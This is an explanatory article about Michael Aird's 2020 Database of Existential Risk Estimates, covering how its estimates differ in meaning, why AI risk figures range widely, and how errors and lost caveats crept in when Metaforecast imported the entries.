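# Michael Aird's Database of Existential Risk Estimates

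## What the database is, why it was made and how it is organised

The Database of Existential Risk Estimates is a public spreadsheet in which each row gives one person's or group's estimate of a probability, such as the chance that humanity will go extinct this century, or that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause this. Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, a group that studies humanity's long-term future, announced it in April 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. In his post, *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), he said he had collected every numerical estimate he could find and asked readers to send him more.

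An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Examples include extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control, for instance to an AI system. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, either from all causes or from one. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the probability that no humans survive. For example, people at a conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100. That estimate excludes outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship over a living population.

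Estimates also differ in what they take as given. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 at about 0.1%. This is an unconditional estimate: the probability that the thing happens, all things considered, including how people will respond to the danger. Ord reached it in two steps. He gave a 5% chance to a full-scale nuclear war breaking out within a hundred years, and a 2% chance to such a war, if it came, ending human potential. The 2% is a conditional estimate, since it holds only if the war happens. Multiplying gives the unconditional figure:

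0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Anyone who quoted the 2% as "Ord's risk from nuclear war" would be out by a factor of twenty.

### One survey and its long life

Aird started the project because of an estimate that humanity had a 19% chance of going extinct before 2100. The estimate comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), a five-page report on an informal questionnaire circulated at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that various disasters would kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. The median estimates for extinction were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, 2% from an engineered pandemic, 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 19% from all causes together.

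Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results cautiously. They had dropped blank answers, although some people may have left a box blank to mean zero, and dropping zeros pushes a median up. They did not report how many people answered. Aird gives the number as 13, citing an appendix by Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of 67 such claims. If all thirteen answered the question about total risk, the 19% median is one person's guess, the seventh answer in order of size.

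Yet Aird was willing to bet that most of his readers had seen figures from this survey, and he believed the figures had contributed to his own change of career. Three articles by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours referred to the survey. He expected the same to happen with the estimates in Ord's new book, *The Precipice*, perhaps for another dozen years.

Aird thought that people who needed a number used whatever estimate they could easily find because hardly anyone had put numbers on the subject, despite its importance. He saw two kinds of harm in this. People deciding whether to work on existential risk, and on which risk, have less information than they could have. They also anchor, meaning that a number they have already seen pulls their own judgment towards it. This can lead to an information cascade, in which people repeat that number or one close to it, and later readers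 may treat the apparent agreement as several separate judgments when there is really only one behind it.

Anchoring on these estimates is mainly a problem if they are inaccurate, and Aird had many reasons to doubt their accuracy. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. Many of the estimates are quick guesses, and it is often hard to tell exactly what the person was estimating. Most people who offer estimates were already worried about the subject, so they may well be more pessimistic than average. Even experts often do badly when they forecast events only a few years away.

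Aird thought it might be ideal for everyone to work out their own figures. But he also thought experts' guesses would plausibly track the future better than most readers' would, though he was not certain and knew of no direct evidence, and most readers had already seen somebody's number. So he collected all the estimates he could, because the anchoring effects of many differing estimates might partly offset each other. Readers would at least see how far the estimators disagree, which makes them less likely to treat 19% as settled. For example, the workbook as it stood on 20 May 2020 (Aird, 2020) listed the philosopher Will MacAskill's estimate of 1% for existential risk in the 21st century and the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 estimate that present civilisation has no better than even odds of surviving to 2100.

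The offsetting works better when the estimators' errors have unrelated causes. If one person guesses too high and another too low for different reasons, a reader who sees both is better off. But if nearly all the estimators are worried people who have read one another, adding more of their estimates does not remove the bias they share. Aird warned on the cover sheet that the estimates were unlikely to be very independent, and he described the offsetting as a hope. He had no test of whether reading forty estimates leaves someone less anchored than reading one.

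Another difficulty is that about two in five of the 67 rows on the main sheet in the May 2020 version came from the two sources that Aird wanted people to rely on less. Ord accounts for 18 rows and the 2008 survey for nine. Their combined share varies widely by topic, with two of the nine rows on AI and three of the four on nanotechnology.

Aird worried that publishing the collection might do harm through anchoring. A world with no public estimates might be better than one with his database, but estimates were already public, and people quoted a single set of figures, sometimes as the final word. He compared the database with that situation and decided to publish. This seems the right comparison, though it is an easy standard to meet.

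The same worry explains why the post offers a blank spreadsheet before the filled one. The blank sheet lists the things people have estimated but leaves out the estimates, and the link makes a copy for the reader to fill in. Aird put it first so that readers could write down their own figures before seeing any, or any more, of other people's. He promised only that these estimates would be "somewhat independent". The day after posting, he asked people who shared their figures to say which estimates they had already seen and whether they had had them in mind. Another forum user, David Manheim, replied that the forecasting site Metaculus already pools the public's forecasts. Aird agreed, but he also wanted estimates of quantities that Metaculus did not yet cover, such as the risk of a dystopia.

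### The workbook

The database has a cover sheet of caveats, followed by four working sheets. Aird put each of Ord's three nuclear figures on a different working sheet. The 0.1% is on the main sheet, which holds unconditional estimates of existential catastrophe and similar outcomes. The 2% is on the sheet for conditional estimates. The 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war is on a sheet for "somewhat less extreme outcomes", since humanity could recover from such a war. The last sheet lists the sources Aird left out, with his reasons.

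An estimate qualifies for the main sheet if it is about existential risk, extinction risk, or how much something lowers the expected value of the future (the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities). The last category includes Dave Denkenberger's 2018 estimate that the risk of nuclear war reduces humanity's far-future potential by about 0.29% each year. When a reader of the copy of *Database of existential risk estimates* on LessWrong, a related forum, asked about the fraction of the universe's reachable resources that would go to good ends, Aird said estimates of this would also be in scope. He declined to add a set of forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because they don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

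The main sheet groups its rows by cause: total risk, AI, biological risk, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change, natural risks and miscellaneous. A final group covers how much various actions might reduce a risk. The conditional sheet has most of the same headings, but in May 2020 it had only six entries, four on AI and two on nuclear war. The sheet of less extreme outcomes had about as few. Aird thought such estimates were further from his main concern and easier to find elsewhere.

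The conditional sheet has few estimates, which matters because unconditional estimates might not be directly relevant to decisions, as a commenter named ofer suggested two days after the post went up. Suppose Alice tells Bob that there is a 5% chance everyone will die of some cause. Taken strictly, the 5% already includes whatever Bob and the rest of humanity will do about it, so Bob can either resign himself or decide that Alice is a crackpot. If she says instead that the chance is 10% unless humanity takes the danger seriously, Bob can use the estimate to think about what to do.

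Aird replied that Alice could add the missing figures, for instance 1% if people make somewhat more effort than she expects. He also thought that unconditional estimates help people choose between risks, since someone who believed AI was a hundred times as dangerous as engineered pandemics would act differently from someone who believed the reverse. The commenter agreed about the example, but said that the belief matters because it changes one's view of what happens without further effort. Their views on the main point were close, since Aird had already said that the most useful estimates would come in pairs, one for the risk if a given group does nothing and one for the risk if many of its members devote their careers to it. The database has few such pairs, and most of its unconditional figures are only rough substitutes for them.

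Each row on the main sheet has eight columns. This is the row for AI in the 2008 survey, with the headings and the note in paraphrase:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimator | Global Catastrophic Risk Conference |
| Date | 2008 |
| Quantity | Human extinction by 2100 as a result of "superintelligent AI" |
| Estimate | 5% |
| Source | Link to the report by Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Has Aird properly read the source? | Yes |
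| Do Beard and colleagues list the estimate in their appendix? | Yes |
| Other notes | The figure is the median. The appendix has a remark that these predictions came without a time frame. Aird thinks that this is incorrect but is not certain. |

Aird was right about the time frame: Sandberg and Bostrom state in their opening paragraph that the question was about disasters before 2100.

Seven of the twelve rows on total risk have a "No" in the column on whether Aird had read the source. Beard and colleagues list all seven of those estimates, so the database reports them second-hand. Aird converted every figure to a percentage and kept the original form in brackets where it differed, so Ord's total became "~17% (~1 in 6)". Some entries are Aird's own calculations from what the source said. The philosopher John Leslie, whose estimate is one of the seven, wrote in 1996 that humanity's chance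 of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 percent", and Aird entered a risk "at or above 30%". For a 2016 article on nuclear security at 80,000 Hours, he multiplied a range of 2–20% by 30%, entered 0.6–6%, and noted that he might be misinterpreting the author.

Readers add to the database by leaving comments, which Aird said he would check and copy into the sheets. In July 2020 Pablo Stafforini pointed him to a quotation from Frank Tipler, reported by the writer William Poundstone, that "we humans will be wiped out this century". Aird added the quotation but left the estimate blank, because he thought Tipler might have meant a probability above 50%, or only that people should pay the possibility more attention.

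The sheet of omissions lists some sources that Aird had not yet read and others containing numbers that he suspected nobody meant as estimates, such as Andrew Critch's 99.99% confidence that an asteroid will not wipe out humanity this century. He also left out surveys of the general public, whose views interested him less. One of these, of 395 people in the United States, had a median of 5% for human extinction within 100 years. That is well below the 19% from the 2008 conference, so the omission may bias the collection slightly upwards, although the main sheet does include a Metaculus median of 1%, as of July 2019, for extinction by 2100.

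### Updates since 2020

By June 2020 the database held about 70 estimates. In a self-review in December 2021, Aird still counted the post among his most useful and called it "kind of crazy" that nothing much like the database had existed before, given how simple it was to make. He had made it within four months of his first post on the forum. He now found the post too meandering and self-doubting, and he had thought of several improvements to the database, which he was trying out in a separate database on nuclear risk. He asked for someone to make an improved copy, and offered to review it, point his own links to it and probably pay for it.

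*Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, an undated set of slides that matches a slideshow Aird mentions in the self-review, lists common problems with work of this kind. One is that collections miss many things and nobody updates them. By 2023 Aird was co-leading a team on AI governance at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, according to *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. His own database has since gone without updates too. In November 2025 its cover sheet still gave "1 May 2023" as the date of the last update and still invited someone to make a better version.

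Nobody seems to have taken him up on it. In October 2022, Froolow (2022) asked in *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* whether similar databases existed. Froolow had noticed that Aird's lacked a handful of forecasts, especially ones on Metaculus, but had also found many there that would have been hard to find otherwise. The replies pointed to various models, surveys and smaller collections, and to a site for searching Aird's database, but not to a successor. As of August 2026, *Database of existential risk estimates* still linked to the original spreadsheet and named no replacement, and none has turned up elsewhere. If the date on the cover sheet is right, the database holds no figure from after 1 May 2023.

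## What the AI estimates measure and whether they can be compared

The AI estimates on the database's main sheet run from 0.05% to 50%, a thousandfold range. Part of that gap is real disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and part comes from people estimating different things. The table shows eight of the main entries. Six appear as Aird recorded them in May 2020, and he added Garfinkel's and Tallinn's later. The last column gives a newer figure where one was found, though it often measures something different from the original.

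| Estimator and date | What the estimate measures | Figure | Caveat | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 from "unaligned AI" | About 10% | Ord meant only to give the right order of magnitude | – |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2017 | An "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 5% | No end date; people who did not reply may think differently | 5% again in 2023, from a survey of 2,778 researchers |
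| Rohin Shah, AI safety researcher, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI systems that work against humans | About 5% | One pathway only; Aird's reading of informal remarks | About 9%, later in 2020 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher, 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI, narrowly defined | About 10% | He called it "kind of a random number" | 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build, 2023 |
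| Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher, 2020 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 50% | No end date | About 35% for an AI takeover within ten years, 2026 |
| James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, 2020 | Existential risk from unaligned AI over 100 years | 0.05% | One pathway only; he asked readers not to take it very seriously | – |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher, 2020 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI in the next century | 0.1–1% | A short answer to a reader's question | – |
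| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype, added after May 2020 | Existential catastrophe this century, perhaps only from AI | 33–50% | Spoken in an interview about AI; he may have meant extinction only | – |

### What counts as a catastrophe, and from what cause

In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said he was not claiming that AI was an extinction risk. He thought an AI system that took control might keep people around as the most interesting thing within its reach. He would still call this an existential catastrophe, because people would no longer decide their own future. So his 10% estimate doesn't directly contradict the 5% estimate from the 2008 conference, which covers only extinction.

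The choice of outcome can change one person's figure a lot. In 2026 someone asked "Buck", the name Shlegeris uses on the Effective Altruism Forum, how likely extinction was in the next ten years. The reply, almost certainly from Shlegeris, put an AI takeover in that time at about 35%. Its author mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who thinks extinction is about 25% likely if AI takes over. Together these give:

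0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09, or about 9%

A journalist could quote Shlegeris at 35% or at 9%, depending on the question. The 9% isn't strictly a ten-year figure, because it relies on Greenblatt's 25%, which covers the 300 years after a takeover. Shlegeris's 50% from 2020 had no time limit, so the drop to 35% doesn't show that Shlegeris has become more optimistic.

Christiano's 10% is the share of the future's value that he expected humanity to lose, on average, by failing to align AI (to make AI systems try to do what people want). It isn't the probability of any event, since a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half would both produce that figure.

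Even people who set out to estimate existential catastrophe may mean different things by it. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, the forecasting researcher Jhrosenberg described trying to write forecasting questions with a definition close to Ord's. After interviewing several experts, the team still had no satisfactory way to judge whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred or whether humanity had lost its long-term potential.

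The cause is unclear too. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), Aird listed five dangers that Ord might or might not have meant by "unaligned AI":

- AI systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want
- systems that try but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator
- systems that pursue what humanity thinks it values, where this differs from what it would value on reflection
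- systems with no aims of their own that destabilise the world as a side effect, for example by upsetting nuclear strategies

Ord's book deals mostly with AI systems that seize control, but it also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI. If his 10% leaves out some of these pathways and they add significant risk, his total for AI should be higher. Shah and Fodor each estimated a single pathway, so their totals for AI should also be higher than the figures they gave, by an unknown amount.

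Among the century-long estimates, differences in the time limit matter less than they might seem to. If the risk were spread evenly over time, a 10% chance by 2120 would be about 8% by 2100. But few people think AI risk is spread evenly, and several entries have no end date.

### How Ord reached one in ten

Ord explained his AI figure to Wiblin and colleagues in two steps. He gave a 50% chance to people creating something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years. If they did, he gave an 80% chance to humanity coming through still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of losing control:

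0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%

Surveys of AI experts and of the public supported his 50%, since both gave about that figure. The 20% was more of a judgment. He argued that people hold their position on Earth because of their intelligence and ability to work together, and that they would be building something that surpassed them in this. The researchers trying to make such systems safe were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

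Wiblin added that 95% confidence in a good outcome would be a strong claim about a technology nobody has built yet. Koehler replied that the 20% is also a strong claim, because it implies that people may well cause something none of them wants. Ord agreed that people would probably not switch on a system they knew would be fatal. But he expected the evidence to stay uncertain and thought the people with the lowest estimates would be the ones to go ahead.

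In his book, Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means roughly 3% to 30%. Aird found even this range surprisingly precise for the subject. Ord was more relaxed in the interview, saying that 2% would not be very different from his 10%, either as a belief or in what people should do about it.

Splitting the estimate into two steps lets a reader update one without redoing the other. The 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century now looks low. A February 2026 survey asked AI safety leaders by what year AI able to do over 90% of jobs would be as likely as not to exist, and the latest answer was 2045. If AI more intelligent than humanity is nearly certain this century and Ord's 20% still holds, the risk is nearly 20%. The 20% might also need changing, since an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare.

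### Whether the figure includes people's response

Ord's total for all causes, one in six by 2120, takes into account that people will probably start taking the dangers seriously. If they mostly keep ignoring them, which he called "business as usual", his estimate is one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expected humanity to remove one, and thought it could basically remove both if it made a serious effort. He suggested that one in three might in some sense be the better headline figure, because it shows how much there is to gain.

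Ord gave no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. But AI and engineered pandemics were the two dangers he named when explaining why he expected people to respond, so such a figure would presumably be well above 10%.

The commenter ofer had this difference in mind when doubting that unconditional estimates could guide decisions. Aird added, in the same exchange in the comments on his post, that a conditional estimate can mislead too. A risk that is 10% if nobody takes the danger seriously might still be 10% if everybody does. Ofer thought their disagreement might depend on how many people would talk themselves out of believing an unconditional figure. Neither had evidence about that.

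A few of the AI estimates come in the pairs that Aird thought most useful. Shah estimated 5%, or about 10% if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing more about it, and later raised these figures to about 9% and about 15%. Christiano said in 2023 that his 15% would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. These pairs show roughly how much each person thinks the effort reduces the risk, but the condition is hard to specify. Ord found business as usual "quite hard to define", and Christiano doubted that a world with no effort at all was a fully coherent idea.

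Compilers can also interpret the same entry differently. Aird treats everything on his main sheet as unconditional. Beard and colleagues, whose appendix lists three of the nine AI entries in the May 2020 version, generally assume that estimates describe business as usual, with people reducing risks about as much as they did at the time. They suspect that this overstates the danger. The 2017 survey's 5% may not fit either reading. It looks more like a conditional estimate, because it concerns the long-run effect of a technology that might never arrive.

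In these examples, changing the outcome or the assumed response changes one person's estimate by a factor of about two to four. Ord's and Fodor's estimates differ by a factor of 200, although both are for existential risk from unaligned AI over a century and Fodor was replying directly to Ord. Different definitions can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so most of it must be real disagreement. Shah criticised some of the inputs to Fodor's estimate and gave much higher ones of his own.

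Some of the disagreement may come from different starting probabilities. Ord rejected, for AI, an approach he associated with traditional science, which gives a radical claim a tiny probability until someone proves it. If many experts expect machines to surpass people, he saw no reason to start by assuming that people will almost certainly stay in charge, and would start somewhere between 5% and 95%. The starting point would hardly matter if there were plenty of evidence, but there is little, so two careful people can read the same arguments and still give very different estimates. Ord accepted that a small amount of new evidence could change his AI estimate more than his estimates for better-understood risks.

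### How the estimators got their numbers

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of estimating existential risk on four criteria. Their ratings are informal, and they were less sure of some than others. The last column matches the methods to entries on Aird's main sheet as of May 2020.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness | On the main sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
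| Abstract argument, such as reasoning from our place in human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low | Some entries on total risk |
| Projecting from past events with a simple model | Low | Low | High | Low | A 2017 estimate for pandemics |
| Fault tree, a map of the failures that could combine to cause a disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Part of Denkenberger's estimate for nuclear war |
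| Bayesian network, which also allows for links between the failures | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium | None |
| Adapting a large existing model, such as a climate model | High | High | Very low | High | None directly |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low | Most AI entries |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | The 2008 and 2017 surveys |
| Pooling that gives some people's opinions more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
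| Training experts, or having them discuss and revise their answers | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium | Roughly, a 2015 report's 0–10% for AI |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Metaculus on human extinction |

Every AI source they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion. In Aird's database, six of the nine AI entries from May 2020 each give one person's opinion, as do Garfinkel's and Tallinn's. Ord's two-step calculation makes his reasoning easier to check, but both numbers are his own judgment.

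Some of the estimators said their numbers were rough. Christiano said he would give different numbers if asked again. Tallinn was fairly confident only that his estimate was in double digits, and placed it between 33% and 50% because those were obvious numbers to choose. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in the database, gave 33%, 40% and 50% in one interview in 2014, and in 2020 gave 5% to 30%, depending on the phrasing. Aird noted that Armstrong may have become more optimistic, or may never have had a stable estimate.

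A survey reduces the influence of any one person's mood, but the same respondents can produce very different results depending on whether they estimate the total risk or each step towards it. Suppose three people put the chance that superintelligent AI arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of extinction if it does arrive at 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but multiplying each person's own estimates gives totals of 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

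Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use more structured methods to estimate AI risk, such as the Delphi technique, in which a panel answers the same questions in two or more rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator shares an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. This would at least show why people disagree, but it might not bring their estimates closer together, and neither do formal models. Two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

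Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to Beard and colleagues in 2020. Like Ord, he split the probability of an existential catastrophe from an event such as a nuclear war into two steps, and he pointed out that they need different kinds of study. The first step is about how wars start, and the second is about how well the survivors would cope and whether the harm reaches the threshold for an existential catastrophe. Baum followed Beard and colleagues in setting that threshold at the collapse of civilisation. Aird added that nobody knows where the threshold lies, which makes the second step even more uncertain. Ord's AI estimate has a similar form, but his threshold is the loss of humanity's potential, which could happen without civilisation collapsing.

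Baum also found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be, and the ratings in the table mostly fit this pattern. He argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. For example, if 2% and 10% call for much the same action, as Ord remarked, more work to decide between them would change little.

In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but said that researchers could easily improve on both. Their original review had suggested some easy ways to do this. A few hours of training makes most people better at judging how uncertain they are, and writing out one's reasoning takes little effort. These improvements may not achieve much for AI, though, because the better-rated methods need data or a working model of the system, and in 2020 nobody had either for AI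 more intelligent than people.

### Estimators who had read one another, and who were already worried

Aird's warning that the estimates were unlikely to be very independent applies to the AI entries, because the estimators mostly knew one another's work. Ord was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had produced the 2008 survey, so any similarity between his figures and the survey's could come from anchoring. Fodor wrote in reply to Ord. When Garfinkel gave his range, a reader proposed a rule of thumb, based partly on Ord's number, of about 10% for people convinced by the classic arguments and about 1% for people who are unconvinced but still expect AI to become very powerful. Aird wrote that just knowing Ord's views moved his own "quite significantly" towards them.

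Shah described his 5% as his opinion before taking other people's views into account. That makes it more useful to someone combining estimates, although nobody can fully forget the numbers they have seen. Beard and colleagues doubted that anonymous online surveys would solve this problem, because the field is so close-knit.

The database also somewhat supports Aird's suspicion that people who publish estimates are more worried than average. The median of the seven individual figures in the first table is 10%, twice the figure from the 2017 survey of AI researchers, most of whom did not work on existential risk. The comparison is weak because the figures measure different quantities and the people who replied to the survey may also be unrepresentative. But wider groups do include people with far lower estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that included superforecasters, people with a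 record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, the middle 90% of non-zero answers for human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Garfinkel thought his own estimate of 0.1–1% was at the low end for people who work on AI safety and governance with the long-term future in mind, but not uniquely low. Aird replied that it was the second-lowest public estimate he had seen. If both were right, other people in the field had similarly low estimates but hadn't published them.

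## How the database has been used and what is lost when its figures are copied

Most of the evidence about who uses the database comes from forum comments. In February 2021, under the announcement that Aird had posted as MichaelA, Risto Uuk wrote that he was working on a project about existential risks for the Foresight Centre, a think tank at the Estonian parliament. The project covered AI, engineered pandemics and climate change, and the European Union's role in reducing each risk. Uuk had found a couple of sources in the database that he hadn't seen before. He didn't name them or mention using any of the figures, so his comment shows that he used the database to find sources, but not that any estimate influenced the parliament.

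In December 2021, Aird wrote that he often saw people cite or recommend the database, though he gave no count. He often recommended it himself, for example to readers of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post that summarised other forecasts.

Other people have reworked the figures. In September 2020 Amanda Ngo of Ought, a research organisation, graphed the median answers to the 2008 conference survey. For AI, these were a 10% chance of at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for extinction. To form a complete curve, her graph spread the other 90% between one death and a million. Aird guessed that the participants would have put more of it on no deaths. Ngo agreed that her curve was probably wrong there, but she hadn't wanted to add assumptions about points that nobody had specified. Although she had copied the medians correctly, the graph could still mislead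 readers about what the participants believed.

Ngo also said that the database made her want more consistent questions, so that people's predictions would be comparable. Aird would have started by clarifying what each person was predicting. *Forecasting thread existential risk*, a LessWrong discussion that Ngo helped to run, asked people to state their definitions, evidence and main assumptions. It is unclear whether the database prompted these requests.

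A comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, apparently by Aird, shows that people can copy the figures carefully. It compares a new survey of AI safety researchers with the database's entries, and puts the new results below Shlegeris's and Tallinn's estimates and level with or slightly below Armstrong's. It adds short caveats in brackets to several of the names, for instance that Christiano's estimate covers only one type of alignment failure. These caveats take only a few words each, but they are harder to include in software that stores every estimate in the same few fields.

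### The import into Metaforecast

Metaforecast is a free search engine for forecasts. *Introducing Metaforecast* (Sempere and Gooen, 2021) announced it in March 2021, when it had about 2,100 active questions from more than ten forecasting platforms, over half of them from Metaculus. For each question, it showed the current forecast, but not its history, and rated how reputable the forecast seemed from one to five stars. Sempere and Gooen were also considering adding probabilities from books, Twitter and elsewhere.

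A few weeks earlier, a forum user had suggested that Aird search Metaforecast's data for estimates he was missing. Aird looked quickly at 120 results and thought most were either already in his database or not very relevant. Nuño Sempere, who led Metaforecast, soon copied estimates from Aird's database. By 16 March 2021 he had put 91 entries from three of its sheets into a single list. Each became a yes-or-no question with a probability for each answer, a description based on Aird's notes, and a two-star rating.

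The probability field holds one number, so any range or limit had to become a single figure. The table shows eight entries in a snapshot of the list from about that date, and what Sempere did with them in the 16 March edits.

| Entry | Aird's database | Snapshot | After the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, extinction in the next century | Probably at or above 3% | 3% | Same |
| Rees, present civilisation survives to 2100 | At most 50% | 50% | Same |
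| Metaculus, extinction by 2100 | Median 1%, mean 8% | 8% | Still 8%, but the description now gives a mean of 7% |
| Armstrong (2020), AI | 5–30% | 17.5% | Same |
| A 2017 paper, pandemics (per year) | 0.0000016–0.008% | 0.004% | Same |
| Tallinn, perhaps only AI | 33–50% | 4,150% | 41.5% |
| Christiano, AI | About 10% | 1% | Deleted |
| Garfinkel, AI | 0.1–1% | 5.5% | Same |

The first two rows turn a limit into a point estimate, and both conversions make the future look safer. The import records "at or above 3%" as 3%, the lowest risk that estimate allows. Rees gave civilisation at most an even chance, and the import records 50%. It also replaces Leslie's "at or above 30%" and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of at least 25% with their lower limits. It does the same to Gooen's own estimate of more than 20% for sentient life lasting billions of years, although there the conversion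 makes the future look worse.

The Metaculus figure errs in the opposite direction because the import uses the mean, which is eight times the median. The same list gives the median for the 2008 conference survey (19%) and the mean for a 2016 survey of AI experts (18%), so the three figures are not all the same kind of average.

For ranges, the import mostly uses the midpoint. This can be a poor summary even when the arithmetic is right. Armstrong said that his answer depended on how the problem was phrased, so 17.5% may not be his answer to any particular phrasing. The midpoint is worse for the pandemic estimate, where the top of the range is 5,000 times the bottom. The midpoint of such a range is almost exactly half the top figure, and the bottom figure hardly affects it. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two ends and takes the square root, gives them equal weight in terms of ratios:

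√(0.0000016% × 0.008%) ≈ 0.00011%

The import's figure is about 35 times higher. Neither is what the paper estimated, which was a range.

The last three rows contain clear errors. Tallinn's midpoint is 41.5%, so the probability field should have contained 0.415. It contained 41.5, or 4,150%, and the probability of "No" was minus 40.5, or minus 4,050%. Christiano's 10% became 0.01 instead of 0.1. Garfinkel's midpoint is 0.55%, or 0.0055, but the import had 0.055, which is ten times too high and more than five times the top of his range.

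All three errors were still there at 11:57 on 16 March, when NunoSempere changed the line breaks in the descriptions (*Daily commit*, 2021). At 12:29 he corrected Tallinn's entry (*Fixed typos*, 2021), and eleven minutes later he removed Christiano's (*Deleted Christiano estimate as it wasn't a probability*, 2021). He was right to remove it, since Christiano had estimated a share of the future's value. Changing 1% to 10% would have corrected the number but still presented it as a probability.

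These edits left Garfinkel's 5.5% unchanged, and no later correction has turned up. Unlike a probability of 4,150%, which is obviously wrong, 5.5% looks like an ordinary estimate of AI risk, close to the 5% from the 2017 survey of AI researchers. A reader who trusted it would think Garfinkel's estimate was slightly higher than the survey's, when it was actually one of the lowest anyone had published.

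Each entry's description offers some protection. It originally repeated Aird's figure after the words "Actual estimate". A second *Daily commit* at 12:14 (NunoSempere, 2021) removed this line from 44 entries where Aird's figure was a single whole-number percentage, but kept it for ranges and limits. Readers of Garfinkel's description can therefore still see "0.1–1%" and notice that 5.5% doesn't match.

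### What the import left out

Some information about the estimates was lost in copying. Aird's column on whether he had read the source is missing, so Leslie's estimate, which the database reports second-hand, looks as well checked as any other. Metaforecast stored the list in two file formats, one of which has no column for the estimator's name or the date. In that version, Ord's 3% estimate for engineered pandemics appears without his name, and its link leads back to Aird's spreadsheet.

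Merging the sheets also obscured Ord's 0.1% estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. Aird had kept Ord's three nuclear figures separate, but the merged list has entries for only two of them, the 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war and the 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. The 0.1% estimate appears only in a quotation in those entries' descriptions, so someone looking for it could easily use a figure twenty or fifty times too high.

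Metaforecast's stars don help readers tell strong estimates from weak ones, because all 91 entries have two. The ratings depended on the platform, the number of forecasts and, for betting markets, the money available for trading. Volunteers who knew the platforms judged how much each factor should count. At launch, Sempere gave four stars to a Metaculus question with over 300 forecasts and two to anything on the betting site PredictIt. The import has no forecast counts, even for surveys, so the survey of AI researchers gets the same rating as Fodor's tentative estimate. A later version of Metaforecast describes the stars as a guide to the quality of an "aggregate forecast", but most of Aird's AI entries are one person's opinion.

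A commenter on *Introducing Metaforecast* asked whether the ratings should ideally depend on the accuracy of a platform's earlier forecasts. Sempere and Gooen did want the ratings to reflect accuracy over time. This can't work for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the ones that came true.

The later version also suggests "X-risk" as a search term and lists other services that have used Metaforecast, including Twitter and Elicit, a forecasting tool. It is unclear whether any of Aird's entries reached them.

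### Hedge drift and the case for numbers

In a May 2021 comment on his post, Aird named hedge drift as a downside he had left out. Hedge drift is the loss of a claim's caveats as people repeat it. The original speaker may say "somewhat" or explain where the claim doesn't hold, but each retelling is a little bolder than the last. Aird thought the database could cause this because it draws more attention to people's numbers than to their exact wording and, especially, the context. He also mentioned memetic downside risk, the broader risk that an idea does harm as it changes in spreading.

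Tallinn's estimate shows how this can happen even when everyone tries to be careful. He gave it tentatively, and Aird entered it as "33–50%" and recorded Tallinn's doubts in the notes. The corrected import lists it as 41.5%, which looks more precise than anything Tallinn said. The description still includes his doubts, but anyone who copies only the headline figure will lose them.

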